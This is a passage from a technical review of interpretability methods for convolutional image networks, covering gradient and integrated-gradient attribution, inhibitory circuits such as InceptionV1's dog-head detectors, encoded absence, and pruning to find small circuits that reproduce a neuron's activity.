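Researchers can avoid some of these errors by running an image through the network and computing the gradient with the ReLUs in place. If a middle neuron is silent, ReLU blocks every route through it. For a single position in each layer, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a_i} = \sum_{m:\, z_m > 0} K_{im}K_{mj},$$

which is the expanded weight with only the active routes included. In the example, the gradient for $p$ is 1 when $p$ is larger than $q$ and −1 when it is smaller. This is a causal effect between neurons, but only for a very small change on one image.

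Averaging gradients over many images can bring the cancellation back. If fine texture is on the left in half the photographs and on the right in the other half, the average gradient for $p$ may be close to 0. *Visualizing Weights* suggests factoring the gradients from many examples into a few major cases instead. For the toy example, this should recover two cases, one where $p$ excites the output and $q$ inhibits it, and one where the roles are reversed.

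Another option is the largest achievable gradient between two neurons, which measures the strongest excitation possible on any input. For $p$ it is 1. This detects the connection that the expanded weight misses, but finding that $p$ can also inhibit the output requires the smallest achievable gradient, which is −1. Adding up only the positive routes gives an upper limit for the largest gradient, but this limit may be too high because an image that activates every neuron on those routes and no others may not exist. Even an achievable maximum shows only what the upstream neuron could do, and the image that produces it may look nothing like a photograph. *Visualizing Weights* proposes these alternatives without testing them.

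### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero even when a neuron has had a large effect. Suppose $y = 2x$ and the output is the smaller of $y$ and 1. At $x = 1$, a small change in $y$ has no effect because the output has reached its ceiling, but without $y$ the output would be 0. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use an example like this to argue for looking at more than the final image. (They print "max" where the example needs the minimum.)

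Their solution extends integrated gradients, a method for scoring input pixels, to neurons inside the network. The computer starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and gradually fades in the real one. At each step, it multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient of the target with respect to that activation, then adds up the results. If $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image and $F$ is the target, the neuron's contribution is

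$$C_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\frac{da_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

For a neuron in a convolutional layer, the contributions from all positions are summed. In the ceiling example, $y$ gets a contribution of 1, all from the first half of the fade-in.

The contributions of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the target's value on the image and its value on the baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this property completeness. It holds only if every route to the target passes through the chosen layer, so in InceptionV1 a researcher has to include all the branches of a module. In a ResNet, where skip connections carry activity around groups of layers, the researcher has to measure after that activity has rejoined the main path.

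Even when contributions satisfy completeness, a neuron's contribution may not equal the effect of removing it. The table below uses the earlier example with canceling routes, where $p$ and $q$ now increase from zero at constant rates. The last column is the output minus the output without $p$.

| $p$ | $q$ | Output | Gradient for $p$ | Integrated gradients for $p$ | Effect of $p$, measured by removal |
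|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Undefined (usually set to 0) | 0 | −2 |

In the third row, $p$ contributes 3 and $q$ contributes −1, and these add up to the output of 2. But removing $p$ lowers the output by only 1, because $q$ then activates the other middle neuron.

The contributions also depend on the order in which the activations rise. In the last row, both neurons get 0 because they rise together. If $p$ reaches 2 before $q$ begins to rise, $p$ gets 2 and $q$ gets −2. If $q$ rises first, the signs are reversed. This matters in real networks because fading in an image at a constant rate doesn't make hidden neurons rise at constant rates. Melander and colleagues describe two versions of the method, one that follows a straight line between images and one that follows a straight line between hidden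 activations. Both are complete, but they can divide the total differently.

### Comparing the scores with removal

A score that takes less computation multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient on the final image. It estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero. Researchers also use gradient scores to prune networks.

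Dhamdhere and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs to compare several ways of scoring neurons with the effect of removing them. For each photograph and scoring method, they removed each of the ten highest-scoring neurons in InceptionV1 separately and measured the drop in the network's score for the top category. The correlation with this drop was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for activation alone.

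The researchers warn that the comparison favors activation times gradient, since removing one neuron at a time resembles taking a gradient. But this similarity is an advantage if we want to know what happens when one neuron is removed. Integrated gradients did better on a different task, selecting neurons for a simple classifier. With five neurons, the classifier was right 69% of the time using integrated gradients and 57% using activation times gradient, averaged over four sets of five categories. With 20 neurons, the figures were 88% and 84%.

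Integrated gradients also identified neurons that jointly affected the network's prediction. Removing an average of 3.7 high-scoring neurons was enough to change the prediction, and only three of the 100 photographs required removing more than ten.

More recently, *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared attribution scores in a recurrent network modeled on the visual system of a fruit fly. The network estimates motion, and its connections fall into 604 classes by the types of cells they link. Dhawan removed each class in turn in ten trained versions of the network and measured the effect on two motion responses. A simple gradient score had average rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.89 with the measured effects, while integrated gradients had 0.78 and 0.61.

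When Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with its average on other stimuli, instead of setting the connection to zero, the correlations for the same gradient score fell to 0.19 and 0.06. A version of the score designed for this replacement reached 0.88 and 0.86. Even the mismatched scores usually ranked the most important connections highly, so they could still help a researcher choose what to test. But a score's size was meaningful only for the intervention it was designed to estimate. The fly network is very different from InceptionV1, but the same caution applies to any gradient score used to predict an intervention's effect.

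The measures correspond to different meanings of "connection":

| Measure | Meaning of "connection" |
|---|---|
| Expanded weight | An extension of the direct weight to several layers, the same for every image |
| Gradient on one image | The causal effect of a very small change on that image |
| Largest achievable gradient | The strongest excitatory effect of a small change on any allowed image |
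| Activation times gradient | An estimate of the causal effect of setting the neuron to zero on one image |
| Integrated gradients | A share of the target's change between a baseline and one image |

Gradient-based measures can describe a neuron's effect on another neuron or on the network's output, depending on the target. If the target is the activation of a car neuron, the result for a wheel neuron describes a connection between the two. When the target is the network's score for "sports car", the result describes the wheel neuron's effect on that score, including through routes that bypass the car neuron.

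### Contribution decomposition in ResNet-50

In a method called contribution decomposition, Melander and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributed to the network's output, specifically the top category's score, using integrated gradients with ten steps per photograph. They then looked for groups of neurons that contributed together.

Contributions cancelled here too. In early layers, neurons with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative contributions at others, so an early neuron can have a small total despite strong effects in both directions. This tendency weakened in later layers.

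To group the neurons, the researchers kept only the positive contributions and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct them from a limited number of patterns, which they call modes. If $c$ is the list of contributions for one photograph, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{c} = Dz,$$

where each column of $D$ lists how much every neuron belongs to one mode, and $z$ lists how strongly each mode is present. Most entries of $z$ are zero. The standard version had three times as many possible modes as neurons, and the reconstructions explained about 85% of the variation in contributions.

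The autoencoder did not receive category labels, but many modes followed particular categories. They followed categories more closely than single neurons did and, in the middle layers, also more closely than modes based on activations did.

The researchers then tested the modes by changing the network. For each of the 1,000 categories, they found the mode that followed it most closely and either removed the mode's highest-weighted neurons or kept only those neurons in the layer. For example, removing 2% of the neurons, chosen from the two modes that best matched the category "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy for that category and left others largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected neurons produced a network that could recognize black widows but not other categories.

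Across categories, eliminating recognition required removing fewer neurons when they were chosen from modes based on contributions than from modes based on activations. This advantage increased sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network. The method also worked for the broader group of dogs, where removing neurons in blocks 12 to 15 from modes associated with dogs stopped the network from classifying them while mostly preserving its accuracy on other images.

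These interventions are good evidence that the selected neurons affect the output, but weaker evidence that the autoencoder found natural groups. This is because the main comparison was with activation modes, and ranking neurons by their average contribution to a category might have selected many of the same ones. The modes also don't show how neurons are connected. All the neurons in a mode belong to the same layer, so they can contribute to the same photographs without affecting one another.

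To see what a mode responds to, the researchers traced gradients from the output back to the pixels through only the mode's neurons. Two modes related to violins highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, and the same mode picked out similar features in photographs from other categories. The resulting maps connect parts of a photograph to the output through a chosen group of neurons, which a feature visualization of a single neuron cannot do.

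The same approach could measure a connection between two neurons if the target were a neuron's activation instead of a category score. Neuron 345 would be a useful test. Neuron 89's expanded weights to it nearly cancel out, but neuron 89 should still contribute positively through the high-low frequency detectors when a photograph has fine texture on only one side of a vertical boundary, whichever side that is.

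## Inhibitory connections and features whose absence matters

A feature visualization reveals little about what stops a neuron from firing. For a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(2a - 3b)$, gradient ascent raises $a$ and keeps $b$ at zero, so the image contains whatever activates $a$ and nothing that activates $b$. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(2a)$ could have the same visualization. Dataset examples don't help, because $b$ is zero or close to it on the photographs that activate the first neuron most.

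This leaves out a large share of the connections. In *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) say that half of all learned weights in a typical deep network are negative. They argue that explaining a neuron by its parts, such as a rabbit detector built from legs, ears and eyes, is incomplete without inhibition.

Networks also need negative weights to compute some functions. If every weight between neurons were positive or zero, raising an upstream activation could never lower a downstream one, so no neuron could compute exclusive or (XOR), which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) gives this limit as the reason networks have negative weights.

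### Left-facing and right-facing dog heads

The best-known inhibitory circuit in InceptionV1 recognizes dog heads. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways that span three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, then feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

The visualizations show a left-facing head for one neuron and a right-facing head for another, but not the inhibition, which appears in the signs of the kernels:

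| Upstream neuron | Kernel to the next left-facing neuron | Kernel to the next right-facing neuron | Kernel to a neuron that accepts both (final step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head | Mostly positive | Mostly negative | Mostly positive |
| Right-facing head | Mostly negative | Mostly positive | Mostly positive |

The left-facing neuron in one layer inhibits the right-facing neuron in the next layer, and the right-facing neuron inhibits the next layer's left-facing neuron. Two neurons in the same layer can't inhibit each other, because activity only moves forward through the network.

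A small calculation shows what this does. Let $L$ and $R$ be the activations of the first pair, and let each later pair compute

$$L' = \text{ReLU}(L - 0.5R), \qquad R' = \text{ReLU}(R - 0.5L).$$

After two such steps, a final neuron adds the two results.

| First pair ($L$, $R$) | Second pair | Third pair | Final neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2 | 2, 0.5 | 1.75, 0 | 1.75 |
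| 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.5 |

In the second row, a slight preference for left becomes a clear one. In the last row, strong evidence for both directions at the same place activates the final neuron half as much as evidence for one direction alone. This is why Olah and colleagues say that the real circuit has "some XOR like properties". If the inhibitory weights were −1 instead of −0.5, the last row would end in 0, as in a true XOR. Two dogs facing opposite ways in different parts of a photograph don't necessarily cancel out, because the inhibition acts only within the area each kernel covers.

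Expanded weights would largely fail to reveal this circuit. Multiplying the toy weights together gives an expanded weight of only 0.25 from $L$ to the final neuron, because the positive and negative routes nearly cancel, as they did for the boundary detectors. Yet raising $L$ from 0 to 3 while $R$ is inactive raises the final neuron's activation by 3.

The layout of the kernels provides detail that the signs alone don't. Some neurons in the circuit respond to a head with a neck, and their kernels detect the head only on the correct side. At the final step, the areas of excitation for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the center in different directions, so the snouts can meet at the same point. The visualization of a neuron that responds to both orientations has a geometry that is impossible in a real dog.

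Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced this design. The network could have detected both directions by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They call the pattern "unioning over cases", in which the network detects two cases separately and then responds to either.

Their account comes from reading kernels. They note that parts of heads also influence the later detectors through more direct pathways. Measuring how much the final neurons depend on the inhibition would require an intervention, such as removing one head detector and recording the opposite one's activation.

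Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found a similar merging of directions after training sparse autoencoders on modules 4a to 4e. In module 4b, features for animals facing left and animals facing right both fed a feature in module 4c. The paper describes that feature in one place as detecting animal faces and in another as detecting animals near the bottom of the image, so its label is uncertain. The result supports the idea that the network separates the directions and then combines them, but it is not evidence for the inhibition, which Bozoukov did not test.

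### The definition of encoded absence

A left-facing head detector fires most when a left-facing head is present and a right-facing one is absent. Hesse and colleagues give a general definition of the second condition. Take an image $x$ and a feature $c$ that could be added to it, and let $z_j$ be the neuron's activation. The neuron encodes the absence of $c$ in the context of $x$ if

$$z_j(x \text{ with } c) < z_j(x \text{ without } c).$$

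They call $c$ a "concept", meaning any family of image patterns with a common effect on the neuron. Dog snouts would qualify, and so would a set of textures without a name.

They also show how to build such a neuron. It needs a negative weight from an upstream neuron that detects $c$, and a source of positive drive:

$$z_j = \underbrace{d}_{\text{positive drive}} - \; w\,a_c, \qquad w > 0.$$

Without the drive, the neuron would be silent whether or not $c$ was present, so later layers would get no information about $c$ from it. The drive can come from another feature, from an average over the previous layer or from the bias. If it comes from another feature, the neuron fires when that feature is present and $c$ is absent, as a head detector does. If it comes from the bias, the neuron fires on a blank image and goes silent when $c$ appears.

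The definition sets no minimum for the size of the drop, so a neuron that loses a thousandth of its activation still counts as encoding the absence of $c$. It also describes a change to the image rather than to an upstream neuron, so the drop could come from a direct negative weight, or from $c$ suppressing another neuron that normally excites the target. An encoded absence is therefore a reason to look for an inhibitory kernel, but doesn't identify one.

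### Suppressing a neuron and failing to excite it

Most features have little effect on any given neuron. A car detector stays inactive on a photograph of a teapot, but that doesn't mean teapots inhibit it. The table compares a neuron that $b$ doesn't affect with one that $b$ suppresses.

| $a$ | $b$ | Sum for $\text{ReLU}(2a)$ | Output | Sum for $\text{ReLU}(2a-3b)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
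| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The outputs differ only in the last row, where $a$ drives the neuron and $b$ is also present. If $a$ and $b$ never occur together in the dataset, we cannot distinguish the two neurons by their recorded outputs. The sums before ReLU differ in both the third row and the last.

This is a problem for descriptions that contain the word "not". Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched automatically for logical formulas that describe where neurons fire in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. They marked the positions where each neuron was in its top 0.5% of activations, and looked for the combination of labeled concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that overlapped most with those positions. They judged 88 of 128 randomly chosen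 neurons to have a meaningful formula, and 10 of these 88 had the form "this AND NOT that". One neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Blue might suppress that neuron, or the neuron might respond to muddy brown water and be indifferent to blue. The search can't distinguish these explanations because it measures overlap, and the formula would be the same for both.

To test whether a feature suppresses a neuron or merely fails to excite it, we can paste the feature into a photograph that already activates the neuron. If the feature suppresses the neuron, the activation should fall by more than it does when an unrelated patch covers the same area. Otherwise, the two patches should have about the same effect.

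Evidence that one neuron inhibits another has to include the upstream neuron. The kernel weights from it to the downstream neuron should be negative at the positions where it fires, and setting its activation to zero on the same photograph should raise the downstream neuron's activation. The photograph also has to contain something that excites the downstream neuron. In the third row of the table nothing does, so removing $b$ leaves the output at 0.

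### Minimization, and attribution on other classes

Hesse and colleagues propose two changes to standard methods. One is to run feature visualization in reverse and look for the image that lowers the neuron most,

$$x_{\min} = \arg\min_x z_j(x),$$

where $z_j$ is the value before ReLU. After ReLU, every image that silences the neuron ties at 0, and the gradient disappears as soon as the neuron goes silent. For $\text{ReLU}(2a-3b)$, minimization produces an image that activates $b$ and not $a$. The ordinary visualization is still necessary, because the minimized image does not show what drives the neuron.

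*Feature Visualization* had already mentioned that optimization can also produce an image that makes a neuron's activation very negative. Hesse and colleagues were apparently the first to interpret such images as showing features whose absence the neuron encodes.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, object to treating inhibition as excitation with the sign flipped. ReLU turns both −1 and −100 into zero, so in a plain stack of layers, training does little to control how far below zero a neuron goes. The image that produces a neuron's lowest value may therefore be accidental, and they report that such images look arbitrary in the late layers of InceptionV1. They recommend studying "maximally tense images", which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a neuron at the same time, and separating each image into its excitatory and inhibitory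 parts. This also distinguishes a neuron that is silent because nothing in the image affects it from one that is silent because excitation and inhibition cancel.

Their objection is persuasive for the minimized image alone. Inhibition changes the output only when something else is activating the neuron, as in the last row of the table. A researcher can still use minimization to find candidate inhibitory features, then add them to images that activate the neuron. Hesse and colleagues did roughly this in their main experiment.

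Their other proposal uses attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image raised or lowered a neuron's activation or a category's score. Suppose a network recognizes Irish setters partly by the absence of a Sussex spaniel's snout. A photograph of a setter contains no spaniel snout, so the map can't highlight one. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the "Irish setter" score on photographs of other categories and look for areas with negative attribution. They call this non-target attribution.

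Negative attributions can be noise, so they alone don't prove suppression. The method also takes a lot of computation when there are many categories, because it needs a map for each image and category pair. Using minimization to choose the images reduces the computation. For each neuron in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues took the ten patches that lowered its activation most and computed attributions only for the photographs that contained them. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for random photographs. The high figure for random photographs could reflect both real suppression and noise.

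### Tests on small networks

Hesse and colleagues first tried both methods on a network they had built by hand, where they knew the right answer. It imitates the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of how flies sense the direction of motion. The input is two consecutive video frames. One first-layer neuron responds to left-to-right motion and another to right-to-left motion. In the second layer, one output subtracts the right-to-left signal from the left-to-right signal (weights 1 and −1), and the other averages the two (weights 0.5 and 0.5).

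For the subtracting output, standard attribution and the most activating patch showed only left-to-right motion, which is half of the right answer. The least activating patch showed right-to-left motion, and attribution on the sequence that moved in both directions gave right-to-left motion a negative score. For the averaging output, the least activating patch had an activation of 0, which correctly indicates that nothing inhibits it.

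A second small network was trained to decide whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colors. Training gave the output for "no green pixel" a positive weight from a neuron for red and blue and a negative weight from a neuron for green, as in the construction. Adding a green pixel to images without one lowered this output from 0.22 to −0.11 on average.

The output for "green pixel" also acquired a negative weight from the red-and-blue neuron, although red and blue pixels carried no information about the answer. An inhibitory connection can therefore exist without helping the network perform the task.

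### Pasting patches into photographs

For each neuron in the last convolutional layer of ImageNet networks, the researchers found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the neuron's activation again. The patches came from real photographs, so this tests minimization with dataset images rather than synthesized ones.

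| Patch added | Average activation, VGG19 | Average activation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the average far more than random ones did. Hesse and colleagues also pasted in the concepts that Mu and Andreas's method marks with NOT, testing only neurons for which the method found such a concept. In VGG19, the average was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones, and in ResNet-50 both averages were 0.15. So in these networks, a concept marked with NOT generally did not suppress the neuron.

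The difference between least activating and random patches was statistically significant for all 512 neurons in VGG19 and for 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most neurons encode absences. This is probably right under their definition, but statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of the effect for a given neuron, and the researchers had picked the least activating patches because those patches gave that neuron its lowest values.

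The averaging method also weakens the result. Some of the reported averages are negative, so they must come from before ReLU. Suppose a neuron has values of 4, 4, 0 and 0 at four positions, and a patch changes the last value to −6. The average falls from 2 to 0.5, but after ReLU the values are still 4, 4, 0 and 0, with an average of 2. A patch in the corner could therefore lower the reported average without weakening the neuron's response to the dog in the middle. The negative values could still matter in ResNet-50, because the network adds them to the skip connection's values before applying ReLU. A more direct test would measure the change after ReLU at the positions where the neuron was already firing.

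The effect also varied with depth. Compared with random patches, the least activating patches reduced the average by two thirds to four fifths in the first and last blocks of ResNet-50, but by only about 15 to 25% in the two middle blocks.

To see which features neurons exclude, Hesse and colleagues looked at neurons that were important for particular categories. The patches that suppressed a neuron often came from similar categories. For example, one neuron responded to parts of border collies, and parts of Leonbergers, another large breed, suppressed it. Similarly, the main source of inhibition in the dog-head circuit is the nearest alternative. This pattern is at odds with the finding that inhibiting images look arbitrary, but Hesse and colleagues chose three of eight patches for each neuron to make the theme clear, and the full sets were more mixed.

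They then tested whether suppression changes the network's predictions. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important neuron in the next-to-last layer and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. The predicted category changed 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of that difference may not come from inhibition, since a patch that shows part of a squirrel monkey is also evidence for "squirrel monkey". When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising above its original value, the predicted category changed 8.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for random patches. This second comparison is a better estimate of the effect of suppression alone, which is small, although the patches were chosen for only one neuron per photograph.

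### Removing a bias that depends on absence

The debiasing test shows how ignoring inhibition can lead to a practical mistake. It uses skin lesion photographs from the ISIC dataset, in which colorful patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a network can learn to classify lesions by the patches. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones.

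A common remedy is to penalize the network during training whenever the patch contributes to the score for the correct category, which here is "benign" because only benign images had patches. But the network can still learn that a patch is evidence against "malignant", so the researchers also penalized the patch's contribution to the "malignant" score for the same images. They trained each version five times and tested it on images with no patches and on images with the bias reversed, where only malignant lesions had patches.

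| Training | Accuracy, no patches | Accuracy, reversed bias | Malignant images with a patch classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Penalty on the "benign" score | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Penalty on both scores | 81% | 59% | 43% |

A network trained without any artificial patches also reached 81% on images with no patches, and from this Hesse and colleagues conclude that penalizing both scores removes the bias. The last column does not support so strong a conclusion, because the network with both penalties recognized 88% of malignant lesions when there was no patch and only 43% when there was one. The patch still suppressed the "malignant" score on many images.

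## Finding the few connections that reproduce a neuron's activity

The diagram of the car neuron in InceptionV1 shows only its connections from detectors of windows, wheels and car bodies. In *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez ask what justifies showing only these three connections, and how much of the neuron's activity they preserve. They add that such a diagram explains the neuron only in terms of features from the previous layer, and doesn't explain how the network detects those features, such as wheels.

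The method removes most of the kernels in all the layers before a chosen neuron, leaving a circuit that runs from the pixels to the neuron. It then measures how closely the neuron's activity in this circuit follows the original.

### The pruning problem

Let $f(\theta; x)$ be the neuron's activation on image $x$ when the network has all its kernels $\theta$. The aim is to find a smaller set $\bar\theta$ that changes the activation as little as possible over $n$ images:

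$$\min_{\bar\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i) \right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\bar\theta\|_0 \le \kappa, \quad \bar\theta_j \in \{\theta_j, 0\}.$$

Here $\|\bar\theta\|_0$ is the number of kernels that remain and $\kappa$ is the limit on that number. The last condition means that each kernel either keeps its original weights or becomes zero.

Engineers usually prune networks to save memory or computation, and they retrain the remaining weights after each cut. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez rule out retraining because they want circuits that already exist in the network. Retrained kernels could learn a new way to produce the same activity.

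There are too many combinations of kernels to try them all. In one example below, there are about $4 \times 10^{43}$ ways to choose 13 kernels out of 12,864. The method therefore scores each kernel by estimating how much the activity would change without it, and keeps the $\kappa$ kernels with the highest scores.

### Scoring the kernels

The scores come from earlier work on pruning, which used them to estimate how removing a connection would affect a network's training error. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez replaced the error with the chosen neuron's activation.

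ActGrad applies activation times gradient to single kernels. If the kernel adds a map $m$ with $H \times W$ positions to its downstream neuron's input, the score on one image is

$$S_{\text{ActGrad}} = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} \left| m_{h,w} \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_{h,w}} \right|.$$

SNIP does the same with the kernel's weights $k_{u,v}$ instead of its map. For a kernel of $U \times V$ weights,

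$$S_{\text{SNIP}} = \frac{1}{UV} \sum_{u,v} \left| k_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial k_{u,v}} \right|.$$

For both scores, the researchers add up the results over all the images.

ActGrad and SNIP can disagree because a kernel applies the same weight at every position. Suppose a kernel with a single weight of 1 passes on an activation of 1 at two positions, and the gradient of $f$ with respect to the signal is 1 at the first position and $-1$ at the second. ActGrad averages $|1 \times 1|$ and $|1 \times (-1)|$, which gives 1. SNIP multiplies the weight by its total gradient, $1 - 1 = 0$, which gives 0.

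Both scores estimate what would happen if one kernel were removed and all the others stayed. But pruning removes thousands of kernels, and a kernel that detects edges for a middle neuron is useless once that neuron has lost its connection to the target. FORCE addresses this by applying SNIP in ten rounds, recalculating the scores in the smaller network after each round of removals. However, each round is meant to preserve the activity left by the previous round, so small errors can add up and the circuit's activity can drift away from the original neuron's.

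As a baseline, the researchers also ranked kernels by the average size of their weights, without using any images. They excluded kernels with no path to the chosen neuron.

### How small the circuits can be

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez tested the scores on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet. They also used an AlexNet they had trained further with a penalty that pushes whole kernels toward zero, because such a network should contain smaller circuits. The penalty lowered its accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%.

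In each network, they picked 60 neurons at random from the third convolutional layer onward. They scored the kernels on 2,000 images, two from each category, and built circuits of 13 sizes, keeping from 99% down to 0.1% of the kernels that can affect the neuron. They then calculated the absolute correlation between the neuron's activations in the full network and in the circuit.

The three gradient-based scores performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in some cases. All three did better than weight size, even in the AlexNet with the penalty. A kernel with large weights can still matter little to the target neuron if it feeds an intermediate neuron that hardly affects the target. Weight size is therefore a worse guide across several layers than in an ordinary weight diagram.

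The researchers then used ActGrad on all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In the version with the penalty, every neuron's circuit had a correlation above 0.99 when half the kernels remained. With 20% or fewer, some neurons quickly lost their original pattern of activity, while a few kept it with only 0.1% of their kernels.

Many circuits of that size don't work at all because they have no unbroken path from the image to the neuron. In the AlexNet with the penalty, this was true of about 6% of circuits when 1% of the kernels remained, 30% when 0.5% remained, and 81% when 0.1% remained. The researchers gave these circuits a correlation of 0.

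Correlation is a more forgiving measure than the one in the original problem, because a circuit whose activations are all half the original values still has a correlation of 1. The researchers also measured the correlations on the same 2,000 images they had used for the scores. Overfitting is less likely without retraining, but new images would have tested the smallest circuits better.

The correlation can still catch errors that the scores miss. Suppose the target simply copies a middle neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(2a - 3b)$, and the dataset has four images:

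| $a$ | $b$ | Full network | Circuit without $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The kernel from $b$ gets an ActGrad score of 0 because $b$ is inactive on the first three images and, on the fourth, suppresses the middle neuron so strongly that the gradient is zero. Pruning would remove the kernel, and the correlation would drop to 0.13. With only the first three images, the correlation would be 1, and nothing would suggest that an inhibitory connection was missing.

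### Thirteen kernels for one AlexNet neuron

Some circuits are small enough to draw in full, such as the one for conv3:56, neuron 56 in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet. The circuit keeps only 13 of the 12,864 kernels that can affect this neuron in the full network, and the neuron's activations on the 2,000 images still correlate highly with the originals.

Each node in the diagram is a neuron and each line is a kernel. The width of a line shows the kernel's ActGrad score, and its color shows the average sign of the kernel's weights. The color is not very informative for a kernel with both positive and negative weights, but the width still shows that the kernel matters.

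A feature visualization labels each neuron, as in the InceptionV1 diagrams, but the researchers generate the image on the pruned circuit so that it shows only what the circuit responds to. In the full network, gradient ascent can raise the neuron's activation through any of the 12,864 kernels. The resulting image might contain patterns that none of the 13 remaining kernels can detect, and no line in the diagram would explain them.

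The ordinary visualization of conv3:56 suggests a complicated pattern, but the thickest lines in the diagram suggest a much simpler one, a magenta dot slightly right of center in the neuron's field of view.

The researchers chose and tested the kernels on photographs, so the simpler description fits the neuron's behavior on ordinary photographs but doesn't show that the original visualization was wrong. The other 12,851 kernels may contribute little on most photographs but a lot on an image designed to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. It would help to run the full network on the magenta dot and measure how strongly the neuron fires.

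### Circuits for particular images

The scores depend on the images, so researchers can also look for the kernels that produce a neuron's response to one kind of image. This can separate the computations of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, and it also works on neurons that respond to a single theme.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez studied an AlexNet neuron, conv4:53, that seems to detect concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and angles, picked one that activated the neuron strongly, and pruned the network for that arc alone. The resulting circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A circuit for an arc at a different angle behaved the same way, and the two shared less than 10% of their kernels. This suggests the neuron combines separate detectors for different parts of a circle.

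They also found a part of the circuit that inhibits the neuron's response to corners. Right-angled corners resemble arcs, so a simple circle detector might also respond to squares. In the full network, corners made the neuron's value before ReLU negative, and circuits pruned for particular corners preserved this effect. A researcher who pruned only for circles could have missed this inhibition.

### Other ways to build the graph

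Several other groups have automated the search for circuits. *Summit*, by Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), builds an interactive graph for each ImageNet category in InceptionV1, with a feature visualization at every node. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, by Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), starts from a small set of images that share something, such as cars. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, by Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), connects groups of similar image regions instead of neurons. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) finds several circuits for a single photograph. *Certified Circuits*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), keeps only the neurons that another method selects consistently when the example images vary.

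| Method | Node | Edge | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* | A neuron | A kernel that survives pruning | Correlation with the neuron's original activity |
| Hohman and colleagues | A neuron | How often one neuron is among the five largest contributors to another | None beyond inspecting the graph |
| Rajaram and colleagues | A neuron, with a set number per layer | Activation times gradient, averaged over the images | Accuracy after disabling the circuit |
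| Kowal and colleagues | A cluster of similar image regions | How consistently a push toward one cluster moves a later layer toward another | Accuracy after suppressing a cluster, and whether strong paths go with high category scores |
| *Granular Concept Circuits* | A neuron | The drop in one neuron when another is set to zero, if both respond to similar images | Category score after disabling the circuit |
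| Anani and colleagues (for vision) | A neuron | Any connection between two selected neurons | Accuracy with all other neurons set to zero |

Graphs of neurons let a researcher look up the kernel behind a connection. Kowal and colleagues instead use clusters, which are directions in a layer's activity. A cluster may involve many neurons, so it can represent things that no single neuron detects. In VGG16, for example, a cluster for wheels and one for asphalt feed a later cluster for wheels on a road. But the method records only the share of examples in which the earlier cluster has a positive influence, so a tiny influence in every example gives a value of 1, the same as a large one.

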